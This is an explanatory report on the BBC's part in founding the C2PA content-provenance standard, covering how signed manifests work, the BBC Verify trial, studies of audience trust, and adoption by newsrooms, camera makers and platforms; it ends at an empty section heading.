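# The BBC and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)

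## Why the BBC co-founded C2PA, and how the standard works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a free technical standard for attaching a signed history, or provenance, to a media file. This history records who or what made the file, when, and how it changed afterwards. The standard's public name is Content Credentials, and its symbol is a small "cr" pin on an image. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, founded the coalition on 22 February 2021 with five companies: Adobe, which makes Photoshop; the chip designers Arm and Intel; Microsoft; and Truepic, which makes software for taking photographs that others can authenticate. The BBC was the only news organisation among the six.

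In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) described the problem as disinformation, misinformation and "online content fraud". Jatin Aythora, then the BBC's chief architect, explained why the BBC joined: "It's vital that news providers play a part in the battle against disinformation." Aythora added that provenance had "the potential" to support audiences' confidence in news.

### Why provenance and not detection

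Engineers from the BBC, Microsoft, the New York Times and the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada set out the reasoning more fully in a September 2020 conference paper, *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* (Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues). Their starting concern was that a forger could put a trusted logo, studio set or presenter on an invented report, and that AI would make this easier. People were also increasingly seeing news on social media rather than on publishers' own sites.

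The engineers weighed three defences. Publishers could teach audiences to be more sceptical, which works but undoes decades of effort to build trust in news brands. They could use software to detect fakes, but the engineers expected little lasting benefit because a forger can train a model against the detector until its fakes pass. Or publishers could mark the genuine material instead, so that it stands out.

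Three years later, a BBC engineer and two Canadian colleagues put the case against detection more strongly. In *Fighting Misinformation with Authenticated C2PA Provenance Metadata*, Earnshaw, Dupras and MacCormack (2023) predicted that detection tools in general use would stay useful for only weeks. This was a forecast rather than a measurement, and it assumes that forgers can get hold of the detector. But the case for provenance holds even if detection sometimes works, because a publisher already knows which files it published and can prove it with old, well-tested cryptography.

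The 2020 group described its system as one part of an answer to disinformation. The system would not detect deepfakes or enforce copyright.

### Two projects, one specification

The four partners called their collaboration Project Origin. It joined three efforts that had begun separately: a New York Times study of how readers respond to information about photographs, a BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada project, and Microsoft's AMP system, which the company's researchers described in *AMP* (2020). The teams found each other through meetings of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, particularly one in London in May 2019.

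In Origin's first design, a publisher computed hashes of a video, which are short values that change if the data change, and put them in a signed list called a manifest. The publisher uploaded the manifest to a central service, which also recorded it on a tamper-proof ledger. When someone played the video, the browser looked up the manifest and showed a signal if the hashes matched. But delivery networks routinely re-encode video to suit different screens and connections, which changes the hashes. Aythora and colleagues therefore planned to hide watermarks in the picture or sound as well, to keep the video linked to its manifest. The BBC's own prototype, a browser extension, instead compared the sound of the clip being played with a stored fingerprint of the original's sound.

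Adobe was addressing the same question through the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which it had launched with the New York Times and Twitter in November 2019 to let photographers and artists attach their names and an editing history to their work. The CAI covered a picture from capture through editing, while Origin covered it from publication to the viewer's screen. If each had developed its own format, newsrooms would have had to work with both. C2PA took over the technical specifications of the two projects, while Origin and the CAI continued with prototypes, teaching and promotion in their own communities.

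C2PA was founded in February 2021, according to its founding announcement, but some BBC pages give the year as 2019, which is when Origin's partners came together. *Media Provenance*, a 2024 paper by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues from the BBC and Norway, dates Origin to 2019 and C2PA to 2020. Origin's date is less clear. On the day C2PA was announced, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote that the partners had set up Origin "last year", meaning 2020. Most likely the teams began working together in 2019 and formalised the partnership some months later.

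### What is in a manifest

C2PA kept Origin's signed manifest, but it is now normally embedded in the media file, or stored online with a link in the file. Bevan and colleagues describe four steps in making a manifest.

The first is to write assertions, each of which is a single statement about the file, such as the capture date, a caption, an edit, or a note that someone used AI.

The manifest also links to the earlier versions and components the file was made from, which C2PA calls "ingredients". A cropped photograph has one ingredient, the full frame, while a montage has several. Each ingredient has its own manifest, so the history can go back to the camera.

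The third step ties the record to the content with a hash. SHA-256, one of the hash functions the standard allows, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same value. The hash must leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash.

The last step is the signature, which the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate ties the public key to a named organisation or device, and the checking software has a trust list of the certificates or certificate issuers it accepts.

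Earnshaw and colleagues explain that the signer signs the assertions indirectly. If the assertions are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $h$ is the hash function, the software first collects $h(a_1), \dots, h(a_n)$ in a structure called the claim, which is then signed. One of the assertions holds the hash of the picture, so the signature protects the picture too. Because the signature itself covers only the claim, software can still check an old manifest's signature when the picture it described is no longer there.

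Viewers start watching a video before the whole file has arrived, so the player has to check it piece by piece. The publisher hashes the video in chunks, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left at the top. This is called a Merkle tree, and the manifest needs only the top value. Each chunk arrives with the extra hashes needed to recompute that value, so the player can check the chunk as it comes in. A video of 1,024 chunks needs ten extra hashes per chunk.

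Software called a validator, such as a website or browser extension, checks all this. In the 2023 account, the validator finds the manifest, checks the signature, traces the certificate to its trust list, recomputes the hash of the content, and compares each assertion with the claim. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out a longer sequence, which includes checks on the time-stamp and on whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, and ends with the content itself.

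### One photograph, from camera to stranger

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street with a camera that supports the standard, and that the camera and all the software along the way work as they should. The camera records the time and place as assertions, hashes the image and signs the result. A validator then reports that the manifest is valid, that the camera signed it and that it lists no earlier history.

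A picture editor then crops out the left third. This changes the data, so the camera's hash can't match the new file, and the editing software writes a second manifest. The new manifest records the steps in C2PA's fixed vocabulary, using terms such as "opened" and "edited", adds a fresh hash and its own signature, and includes the camera's manifest as an ingredient. The validator checks the newest manifest first and finds that the content matches. It then checks the camera's manifest, where it can confirm the signature and the assertions about time and place, but not the original hash, because the full frame isn't in the file. A reader learns that a camera signed a photograph and that someone later edited it, but can't tell what was in the missing third unless somebody included a thumbnail of the original.

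When the BBC publishes the picture, it adds a third manifest with a caption and its own signature. The validator then shows the BBC as the latest signer, along with the two earlier stages. If the website shrinks the picture after the BBC signs it, the hash no longer matches, so the BBC has to sign every size it publishes.

Now a stranger copies the picture and paints a drowned car into the water. The validator's report depends on what else the stranger does.

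| The stranger's next step | The validator's report |
|---|---|
| Leaves the BBC's manifest in place | Invalid: the content doesn't match the signed hash |
| Rewrites the stored hash to fit the new picture | Invalid: the assertion doesn't match the claim. If the stranger rewrites the claim too, the BBC's signature fails |
| Strips the manifest out, or posts a screenshot | No Content Credentials |
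| Strips it out and signs a new manifest | A valid signature in the stranger's name, or an unrecognised signer if the certificate isn't on the trust list |

The stranger cannot in any of these cases pass the altered picture off as one the BBC signed, which was the threat the Origin engineers began with. Protection is weakest in the third row, where there is no manifest. The validator has nothing to compare, so it reports the same result as for any ordinary unsigned picture. A watermark or fingerprint can lead back to the original record, but only if the publisher set one up beforehand. The first row also has a weakness, because a mismatch looks the same whether the cause was a painted car or a website's harmless recompression.

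Every check would still have passed if the photographer had staged the flood with a fire hose, because a valid record shows who vouches for a file but doesn't prove that the scene is genuine. C2PA deliberately set this limit in its guiding principles, which rule out "value judgments" about provenance data and confine the standard to whether the record is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering.

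### The BBC's part in writing it

According to Bevan and colleagues, C2PA concentrated on assertions, the provenance chain and the trust model for version 1. Assertions are the statements a signer might want to make about a file. The provenance chain links several stages of editing into one history, and the trust model connects the statements to the identity of whoever signed them. These were the coalition's priorities and cannot be credited to the BBC alone. Leonard Rosenthol, an Adobe scientist, chaired the technical working group.

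Earnshaw and colleagues report that BBC staff took part in the technical groups and reviewed the drafts from a broadcaster's perspective, paying particular attention to how media is distributed. They also wrote simple programs to generate manifests and exchanged files with other members to test whether software written independently from the same specification was compatible. This testing mattered because a standard is of little use if only its authors' software can read the files.

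Nigel Earnshaw, Charlie Halford, Judy Parnall and Laura Ellis, all of the BBC, signed both the Origin paper of 2020 and the BBC's paper of 2024. Earnshaw was also lead author of the 2023 paper, which Ellis reviewed before publication. Halford, a lead architect, presented the Origin paper for IBC, the broadcasting industry's annual convention. Parnall works on standards in BBC Research & Development.

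At least two features of version 1 closely fit a broadcaster's needs, whoever drafted them. One was chunk-by-chunk hashing, which was already in Origin's design. The other was the endorsement, which let a publisher authorise a named platform to re-encode its video. The platform would then sign a new manifest that included the publisher's manifest as an ingredient, with the authorisation attached, so a viewer could see that the change was technical and that the publisher had agreed to it. This was a neat solution to the re-encoding problem, but it relied on platforms to do the extra work. Version 2.0 of the core standard dropped endorsements.

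The 2023 paper argued for three uses in newsrooms. Publishers should sign what they put out, at first as an organisation and eventually by programme or reporter. They should check incoming material to separate signed files from what the paper called "AI generated noise". They could also add endorsements to lend credibility to reports that travel outside their usual markets. The BBC's first public use was signing, in a 2024 trial with its BBC Verify team.

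In 2020 the Origin group wanted unsigned material to be treated as neutral, since hardly anyone would be signing at first, and insisted that the system must not become a barrier for small publishers. By 2023 Earnshaw and colleagues expected that, after a transition, unsigned material would look suspicious, much as a company's website does without a padlock. These positions are compatible only if signing becomes cheap and easy for everyone before people start to distrust unsigned material. The 2023 paper doesn't explain how to ensure that.

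### Versions since 2021

C2PA published a draft of the standard on 1 September 2021, according to its *News* page, and C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 the following January. Aythora, by then the BBC's director of research and development, called it "a huge achievement" for so short a timescale. Version 2.0 followed in January 2024. C2PA (2026) extended the standard to live video with version 2.3 in early 2026. The current version is 2.5, dated 9 October 2026.

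A change since version 1 affects the flooded street example. Under C2PA's newer rules, the signature on a manifest belongs to an approved hardware or software tool, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. A publisher's name goes into a separate identity assertion, which the publisher signs with a second certificate. So for the publication stage of a new picture, the validator would report which program made the record and that the BBC signed the identity assertion.

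In July 2026, the BBC still had its seat on the steering committee, which directs C2PA's work. IPTC listed it that month with Adobe, Microsoft, Truepic and six members that joined later. The other two founders, Arm and Intel, are no longer on the list. CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* names Parnall as a committee member, and C2PA's announcements through the end of July mention no departure by the BBC.

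## How BBC News signed its images, and what audiences made of it

The BBC first showed Content Credentials to the public on 4 March 2024, in a story about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) announced a "limited trial" that day with BBC Verify, the newsroom team that checks pictures and video from outside sources. The BBC wanted to learn whether readers would value seeing those checks, and whether this would raise trust.

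### One video from Haiti

PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) described the signed item, a video of a gunfight in a cemetery. The trial covered footage shot by members of the public, usually on devices that don't sign their files. With no manifest to go on, BBC Verify's journalists had to check the video by hand. They worked out where the person filming had been, and searched for earlier copies online but found none. They also routinely look at a file's metadata and compare the weather in the picture with the weather at the supposed time and place.

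The journalists entered their findings in the tool the BBC already used to manage such material. Bevan and colleagues explain that engineers had added a plugin that turned the entries into assertions. The engineers used the format of ClaimReview, a public vocabulary that fact-checkers use to describe a claim and their verdict on it, and filled in only the fields that fitted. The software then signed the file with a certificate from Truepic. The process added almost no work for the journalists.

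A journalist then placed the signed item in the article, with a panel underneath. Readers could open the panel to see how BBC Verify had checked the video. The panel also linked to the Content Credentials website, where a validator examined the file again.

Journalists at BBC Verify verified the video themselves, and the BBC used C2PA to sign their account of how they did it. PetaPixel wrote, incorrectly, that the BBC had verified the video using the Content Credentials tool. The video's signed history began in the newsroom with the journalists' conclusions about time and place, whereas the history in the flooded street example began with a time and place recorded by a camera. If BBC Verify had put the cemetery in the wrong city, every technical check would still have passed, as with the staged flood.

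Bevan and colleagues give two reasons for starting with user-generated content. BBC research had found that people trusted it more than professional pictures, and it was the material most likely to come from an unknown source. Journalists therefore had to check it anyway, and their notes could stand in for the data that cameras might one day supply. The second reason is better, because a label can do less to raise trust in pictures that people already trust more.

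### What people wanted to see

The BBC based the panel's design on research it had begun in 2021, including a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15. People wanted a description of the image, its time, date and location, and the names of its photographer, owner and publisher. They also wanted to know whether anyone had verified it and how, whether anyone had edited it, and whether AI was involved. In the survey, 89% agreed the information was useful and 76% preferred a medium amount of it. People under 35 cared more about who had made, owned and published a picture, while older people cared more about facts such as date and time.

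The interviews revealed some difficulties with wording. People mainly wanted to know whether an image had been edited at all, but they worried about edits that changed its meaning, and most newsroom edits don't. They accepted generated images in news only in reports about AI. Ideally, they wanted an independent body to verify images, which the BBC's panel couldn't offer because the BBC both published the images and vouched for them.

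C2PA recommends four levels of disclosure. The first is a sign that a record exists, and the second is a short summary. The third and fourth add much more detail for anyone who wants to investigate. The BBC concentrated on the first two. People said they wanted to see the text and an unobstructed picture together without leaving the page, and drop-down lists did better in the BBC's tests.

Some people may want something quicker, such as a traffic light. The BBC rejected the idea because it could mislead. Green would mean that the record was intact, but many readers would take it to mean that the picture was true. A photograph of a staged flood could get a green light, and a genuine photograph could get a red one because a website had recompressed it. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the same request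 in an experiment on social media posts. Ritchie worked at the BBC, and two of the other researchers worked at Adobe. One participant liked how a change of colour showed a problem with the image, but the colour actually showed a problem with the record. The paper advises leaving colour out of early designs.

### A neutral average and an 83% approval

The BBC tested how provenance information affected trust in editorial photographs, stock pictures and user-generated images. Bevan and colleagues describe the effect as mainly neutral, with some signs of increased trust, and report that people who didn't use the BBC came to trust BBC News content more. Without provenance information, people trusted user-generated images most and editorial photographs least, but with it they trusted all three equally.

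Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reported a fuller account that two BBC researchers later gave at a conference. They said that adding provenance significantly raised trust among people who don't use the BBC but made no difference among BBC users, whose trust was already high. It also raised trust in editorial photographs to about the level of the other two types. Neither account gives the size of these gains, so it is hard to know how much they would matter to a newsroom.

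Figures from the BBC website are much more positive. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, cite a BBC study in which the credentials increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. They don't give the number of participants or say how the BBC recruited them, but Bevan and colleagues say the trial collected feedback from readers who had interacted with the panel. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?*, much of which the BBC wrote, calls the response from surveyed users "very positive".

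Both results can be true, because they most likely concern different people answering different questions. People who open a panel about how journalists checked a video are already interested in the subject, and few readers open one. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, by Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, reports a small experiment on a mock news site in which between 2% and 6% of participants clicked on a label for an explanation. Suppose 10,000 people read a story, 400 open the panel and 100 of those 400 answer a question about it. If 83 say that it raised their trust, the approval rate is 83%, but average trust among the 10,000 may hardly have changed.

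Asking people whether a feature made them trust something more also encourages them to say yes. The mainly neutral finding came from a harder test, which compared ratings from people who saw the feature with ratings from people who didn't. It is therefore a better guide to how a label would affect the BBC's whole audience.

### An experiment with 6,114 people

Trattner and colleagues at the University of Bergen ran the largest of these tests in October and November 2024 and published it in 2026 at ICWSM, an academic conference on social media. Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian effort to bring C2PA into newsrooms, says it commissioned the study, so one of the study's backers had an interest in the result, but the researchers published their data and materials.

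The polling company YouGov recruited 6,114 adults, roughly 2,000 each in Britain, the United States and Norway. Each person saw six previews of news articles, each with a headline, an image and an opening paragraph. Three came from an outlet that surveys show is widely trusted in the person's country, and three from one with low trust. Britons saw BBC News and The Sun, Americans saw CBS News and HuffPost, and Norwegians saw the public broadcaster NRK and the news site ABC Nyheter.

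The researchers tested four versions of what appeared under the images: no label, a Content Credentials logo, a label with details such as the source, date and place, and a full panel that also described any edits and how the outlet had verified the image. They randomly assigned each participant one version for the trusted outlet and one for the other. Participants then rated how clear the image's origins were, how credible the outlet's images seemed, and how far they trusted the outlet.

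All three ratings used seven-point scales. These are the average gains over previews with no label:

| Label | Clarity about the image | Credibility of the images | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The full panel raised average trust in an outlet from about 3.9, without a label, to about 4.4. With a sample this large, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the labels accounted for only about 2% of the variation within each person's trust ratings. The logo alone raised trust only slightly overall, and not at all in the United States.

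Trust rose slightly more for outlets with low trust. Each step up in detail added an extra 0.053 points to their ratings, or about 0.16 over the three steps. Their ratings were more than a point below those of the trusted outlets, so even the full panel would close only a small part of the gap. The researchers found no sign that the effect on trust depended on age, sex, politics or general trust in the media.

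The researchers suggest that labels make images more credible, and that credible images make the outlet more trustworthy. When they controlled for image credibility, the label had no separate effect on trust in the outlet. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who already think well of an outlet may also rate its images as more credible.

The Bergen results differ from the BBC's on two points. According to Project Reynir, the BBC found that a high level of detail raised trust no further than a medium level, whereas in Bergen's experiment the fullest panel did best. The BBC also saw gains among non-users and none among its own users, while Trattner and colleagues found that labels did slightly more for people who already used the outlet, adding about 0.12 points of image credibility with the fullest panel. But Bergen's comparison of users and non-users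 covered image credibility and clarity, whereas the BBC measured something closer to trust in the outlet. It would be rash for the BBC to plan around either finding.

Unlike readers of a news website, participants in the experiment also saw the details without having to open anything, which the researchers think probably made the labels look more effective. The experiment used stock and editorial images, mostly with stories about finance and economics, so the results may not apply to a video of a gunfight sent in by a stranger.

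The C2PA logo accounted for 0.13 of the 0.50-point gain, and the rest came with the added information, much of which a newspaper could print under any picture. No participants saw that information in an ordinary caption without the logo. People may simply like to know who took a photograph and when.

### More trust and better judgement

The BBC's tests and the Bergen experiment can't show whether labels help people spot a fake. Both measured trust, and Trattner and colleagues deliberately left out AI-generated images. Higher trust is good only if the image deserves it. Suppose readers rate their trust in genuine pictures at 5 out of 7 and in fakes at 3, and a label adds half a point to both. Trust has gone up, but the gap is still two points, so readers are no better at telling the pictures apart.

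Where the researchers couldn't find a date, place or description for an image, they made one up for the Bergen labels, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. This is a normal way to keep an experiment consistent, but it means people responded to how the panel looked, not to any signature behind it. A dishonest website could print a similar panel as plain text and might win some of the same trust, because the cryptography protects readers only if they or their software check it.

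Feng and colleagues had studied how people judged claims as well as how much they trusted posts. They showed 595 people in the US and Britain nine posts in an imitation of Twitter, first without provenance records and then with them. Most of the posts came from Snopes, a fact-checking site, so the researchers knew whether the claim attached to each picture or video was true. Participants used five-point scales to rate how much they agreed with each claim and how much they trusted each post.

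When all the records were intact, agreement with false claims fell by 0.35 points and agreement with true ones barely changed, so people had become slightly better at telling them apart. Some of this could be because everyone saw the same posts twice, with the labelled version second. A bigger problem is that the researchers wrote accurate histories for the doctored pictures, showing the separate images that went into each one, and real forgers have every reason to leave that information out.

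The same experiment showed that labels can damage trust in honest reporting. About half the participants saw a feed with some incomplete or invalid records. Trust in one genuine news article fell 1.13 points further among people who saw an invalid record than among those who saw an intact one. For another article, trust fell 0.48 points further with an incomplete record. Both groups rated the posts twice, so repetition can't explain the difference. Many participants apparently thought a fault in the record meant a fault in the picture. This danger is limited on the BBC's website, where the BBC controls the file from signing to display, but serious on any platform that breaks signatures when it resizes images.

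People can also read too much into a good provenance record. Forstner and colleagues tested a mock news site on 202 people and found that labels raised trust in articles but had no significant effect on trust in the images, which is odd if labels work by making images more credible. When asked what the label meant, 44% of those who had seen one chose "How trustworthy the article is", although it referred only to the picture. The groups were small, and the study measured trust in articles by asking people whether they trusted the one they had just chosen more than three others. Still, this is the misunderstanding that *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns of, in which viewers take a credible record as proof that the content is true.

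### After the trial

The BBC doesn't seem to have started signing its content routinely after the trial. IPTC describes France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, as the first news provider to routinely sign its daily output. It began in September 2025, eighteen months after the Haiti story.

IPTC also runs a monthly check on the metadata in publishers' pictures. Its *BBC News* page for October 2026 covers the main images of 20 stories from the BBC's UK news feed, and none carried C2PA data. The sample is small and excludes the panels inside BBC Verify articles, so the feature may still be in use there. The BBC may also sign some pictures that lose their manifests before they reach readers. IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains that publishers and the networks that deliver their pages often strip metadata from images.

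Other newsrooms have hardly got further. In November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* found C2PA data in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 news sites. For now, readers will see labelled pictures mixed in with many more unlabelled ones. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists people's response to this mix as one of the questions that still need research.

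## The BBC's campaign for adoption by newsrooms, camera makers and platforms

The BBC's Charlie Halford said adoption was "rolling without us needing to push it" in *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?* (Pennington, 2025), published twenty months before IPTC found C2PA data in so few news pictures. The article also reported that no broadcaster had yet implemented the standard, and Halford said it was "still in trial phase" at the BBC.

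Both could be true because the companies taking up C2PA fastest were mostly not news organisations. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged support, and Halford said that generative AI had "lit a fire under C2PA". But a news picture reaches a reader with its history intact only if the camera signs it, the newsroom's software keeps the record, the publisher adds a signature that validators recognise, and the platform leaves everything in place.

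### Cameras and phones

Sony joined the steering committee in March 2022 and later updated its Alpha stills cameras, which many photojournalists use, so they could sign pictures. Pennington says the signature includes depth information, which helps show whether the camera was pointing at a real scene or a photograph of one.

Cameras that could sign video took longer to arrive. In July 2025 Sony launched the PXW-Z300, a news camcorder that it believes was the first to put digital signatures into video files. The BBC and Sony tested it with 19 other partners and showed the results at IBC that September.

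Sony (2025) describes a demonstration film featuring Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent. BBC engineers used Aleph, a video model from the AI company Runway, to put artificial backgrounds behind real footage. Viewers could spot the alteration by checking the Content Credentials. Emmott's *Power to the people* reports that the partners signed the video in the camera and again at publication.

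This was good evidence that a news camera and a publisher could both sign video with equipment already on sale. It didn't test the system against forgers, because the partners altered the footage themselves and had reason to keep its provenance record. Neither signature covered the editing a newsroom does between filming and publication.

Professional cameras are a small part of the problem. Halford told Pennington that user-generated content came in much larger volumes, and hoped that Google would address it through Android and its Pixel phones. Google added Content Credentials to the Pixel camera app six months later. Phones also get frequent software updates, whereas Halford described cameras as fixed hardware that changes little.

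Phones have since also moved ahead of dedicated cameras in C2PA's conformance programme, which approves products that sign files. Google's Pixel camera app has passed, but no dedicated camera had done so by mid-2026. A validator that relies only on C2PA's current trust list may therefore recognise a picture from a bystander's phone but not one from a photojournalist's camera.

### The edit suite

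For editing, the BBC planned largely to wait for its suppliers to support C2PA. Halford said that making every step of a news edit compatible would cost a lot, and hoped that most editing products would eventually support the standard at no cost to the BBC. Judy Parnall similarly told Emmott that certification would be almost free if all the equipment in the chain handled credentials. But the BBC also uses custom software, which only the BBC can change.

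Tami Hoffman of ITN, which makes news programmes for British television, told Pennington that the cost of hardware and of changing a whole newsroom's workflow was holding many newsrooms back. Adoption also involves editorial work, because a signed file from a war zone may contain the exact position of the person filming, and someone has to decide whether to remove the location before publication.

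Suppliers haven't yet added C2PA support to all the tools newsrooms need. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on AI disinformation in Ukraine and the state of C2PA, notes that Adobe Premiere supports the standard but specialist news-editing software doesn't. Broadcasters would also need support in their archives, video servers and encoders. Few customers demand the feature, so suppliers have little reason to add it, and newsrooms can't use it until they do. Kodera recommends that broadcasters include C2PA support in their requirements when they buy equipment, which could break this deadlock.

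### A list of verified publishers

A signature is of little use to readers unless their software can tell whose it is. A forger could make a certificate in the name of "BBC News Live" and sign a doctored picture with it. IPTC and Project Origin therefore set up the Origin Verified News Publishers List, with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as the first participants.

A news organisation applies under the name of its registered legal entity. Once IPTC has verified its identity, the organisation can get a certificate, which goes on a public list that validators can load. IPTC does not judge an organisation's editorial position. This keeps IPTC from becoming a licensing body for journalism, but it also means a registered propaganda outlet could in principle qualify.

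BBC staff play a large part in running the scheme. Halford leads the governance working group of the IPTC's Media Provenance Committee, which took over Origin's work, and Parnall leads the advocacy and education group. Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada chairs the committee.

The BBC also helped with a checking tool. IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool* introduces it "with thanks to the BBC". The tool checks that the signature is valid, then looks for the signer's certificate on the publishers' list. If the certificate is missing, the tool still shows the file's metadata, but with a message that the signer isn't a verified news publisher, which is the warning a reader would need about "BBC News Live".

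The list has grown slowly. IPTC names eight publishers: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions, Ireland's RTÉ, the French news agency AFP and the Norwegian news agency NTB. Other publishers are obtaining certificates. Publishers on the list don't necessarily sign everything they publish. The BBC, for example, has published unsigned news pictures.

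C2PA retired its interim trust list at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one tied to the conformance programme. IPTC's list is still needed because C2PA's list covers products rather than publishers. A validator that doesn't also load IPTC's list may treat the BBC's certificate as unknown. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* describes work with the makers of validators to win "widespread acceptance", but doesn't name any social media platform that uses the list.

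Critics object that paid certificates favour large, established outlets. IPTC replies that it will issue certificates to broadcast, print and online publishers, and that any news organisation can express an interest. IPTC began with Truepic as the only issuer, but it has added GlobalSign and now accepts any organisational certificate that meets C2PA's rules, so publishers can choose between issuers.

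So far, though, the named members are six public broadcasters and two news agencies. IPTC's openness will mean more once a local paper or a small investigative site joins. The certificate may not be small publishers' main obstacle, given what Hoffman said about the cost of everything else. C2PA's free software helps them sign finished pictures, but not rebuild the systems that handle those pictures.

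### Norway's 80% target

In Norway, an industry group has tried to solve the problem for the whole country. Media Cluster Norway, based in Bergen, runs Project Reynir with partners that include NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV 2, the newspaper group Schibsted and NTB. The project received 12 million kroner from the funder Agenda Vestlandet, including 2 million for preliminary work.

Its goal is adoption by 80% of the Norwegian news industry. Svela, then the group's chief executive, and Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) both stated this goal without a deadline. The main grant was due to run until the summer of 2026.

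Media Cluster Norway's *Project Reynir Shapes the Global Conversation on Media Provenance* (2026), published that June, covers audience research, designs for news sites and a guide to newsroom workflows developed with CBC/Radio-Canada. It gives no figure for how many newsrooms use C2PA. Media Cluster Norway would probably have announced the number if it were close to its 80% target, so adoption is most likely well short of that.

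Norwegian newsrooms wanted their own icon, partly because readers might associate the official "cr" pin with American technology companies. The project and TV 2 tested a version with the letter "i" on 2,032 people. Only 28% identified the new icon on the page, but 79% understood that it offered more information. When asked to choose, 64% preferred the "i" and 3% the "cr".

An "i" is a sensible choice for Norwegian readers, but if newsrooms in each country choose a different icon, readers may not realise that the icons all stand for the same credentials. That could make it harder for people to get used to credentials on the big platforms and then expect them on other sites, as Parnall hopes they will.

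### What the platforms do with the records

Several platforms and AI companies have joined the steering committee. C2PA's announcements show that Google joined in February 2024, OpenAI that May, and Meta and Amazon that September. TikTok followed in July 2026. Twitter had joined in May 2021, but by March 2025 Pennington was listing X, as it is now called, among the main absentees.

C2PA membership hasn't ensured that platforms keep Content Credentials. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. None preserved the credentials, and only one told users that the video wasn't real.

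That same month Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test of labelling. Its journalists published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe conceded that platforms' display of C2PA data was "inconsistent" and said that many read the data but sometimes used it only internally.

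Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues then tested a wider range. They used ten AI tools to generate photorealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account on 21 September, and looked for labels 24 hours later.

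| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator (March 2026) | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

In September, 36 of 59 uploads carried labels, or 61%. Labelling has probably improved, but the two tests used different tools and the second was small, so Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is not a reliable measure of how much. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube were also easy to miss because users have to open a description to see them.

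The 61% includes files from tools that didn't attach a C2PA record, one of which added only a visible watermark, so it isn't a success rate for C2PA either. The platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads (74%) from the six tools that did attach one, though a platform may have relied on another mark in the same file. TikTok had joined the steering committee two months earlier and lists C2PA among its detection methods, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although OpenAI attaches C2PA records.

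IPTC traced many of the failures in March to incompatible choices. Meta's AI tool marked its pictures with an older IPTC metadata field instead of a C2PA manifest. Instagram read that field but apparently not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but missed Google's C2PA records because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the standard. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of mark. This would be easy, and it's odd that companies on the committee that directs the standard hadn't already fixed the problem.

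Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original provenance signals, which is the more serious finding for the BBC. The exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently added new C2PA data about its own AI labels, and YouTube sometimes did too.

A platform can therefore read a manifest, label the post as "AI" and discard the manifest. The label may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether AI made the picture. It doesn't help with a BBC photograph that wasn't made with AI, because viewers need the BBC's signature to confirm the source. A platform that strips manifests will also strip the BBC's, though these audits don't measure how often publishers' names are preserved, because none of them tested signed news photographs.

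Adoption of C2PA did continue after Halford's remark, mainly as a way to label AI output. C2PA reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using a combination of Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. The BBC had wanted a way to recognise genuine news, and that use still needs promoting.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on their output, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent deepfake labels as one way very large platforms can reduce serious risks. Neither provision requires platforms to show that a photograph came from a newsroom.

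Platforms often fail to label even deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand, most of which they had found by searching for subjects such as floods, war and politics. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified on these sensitive subjects, and the posts had a median of 160,000 views.

### From Salford to Tokyo

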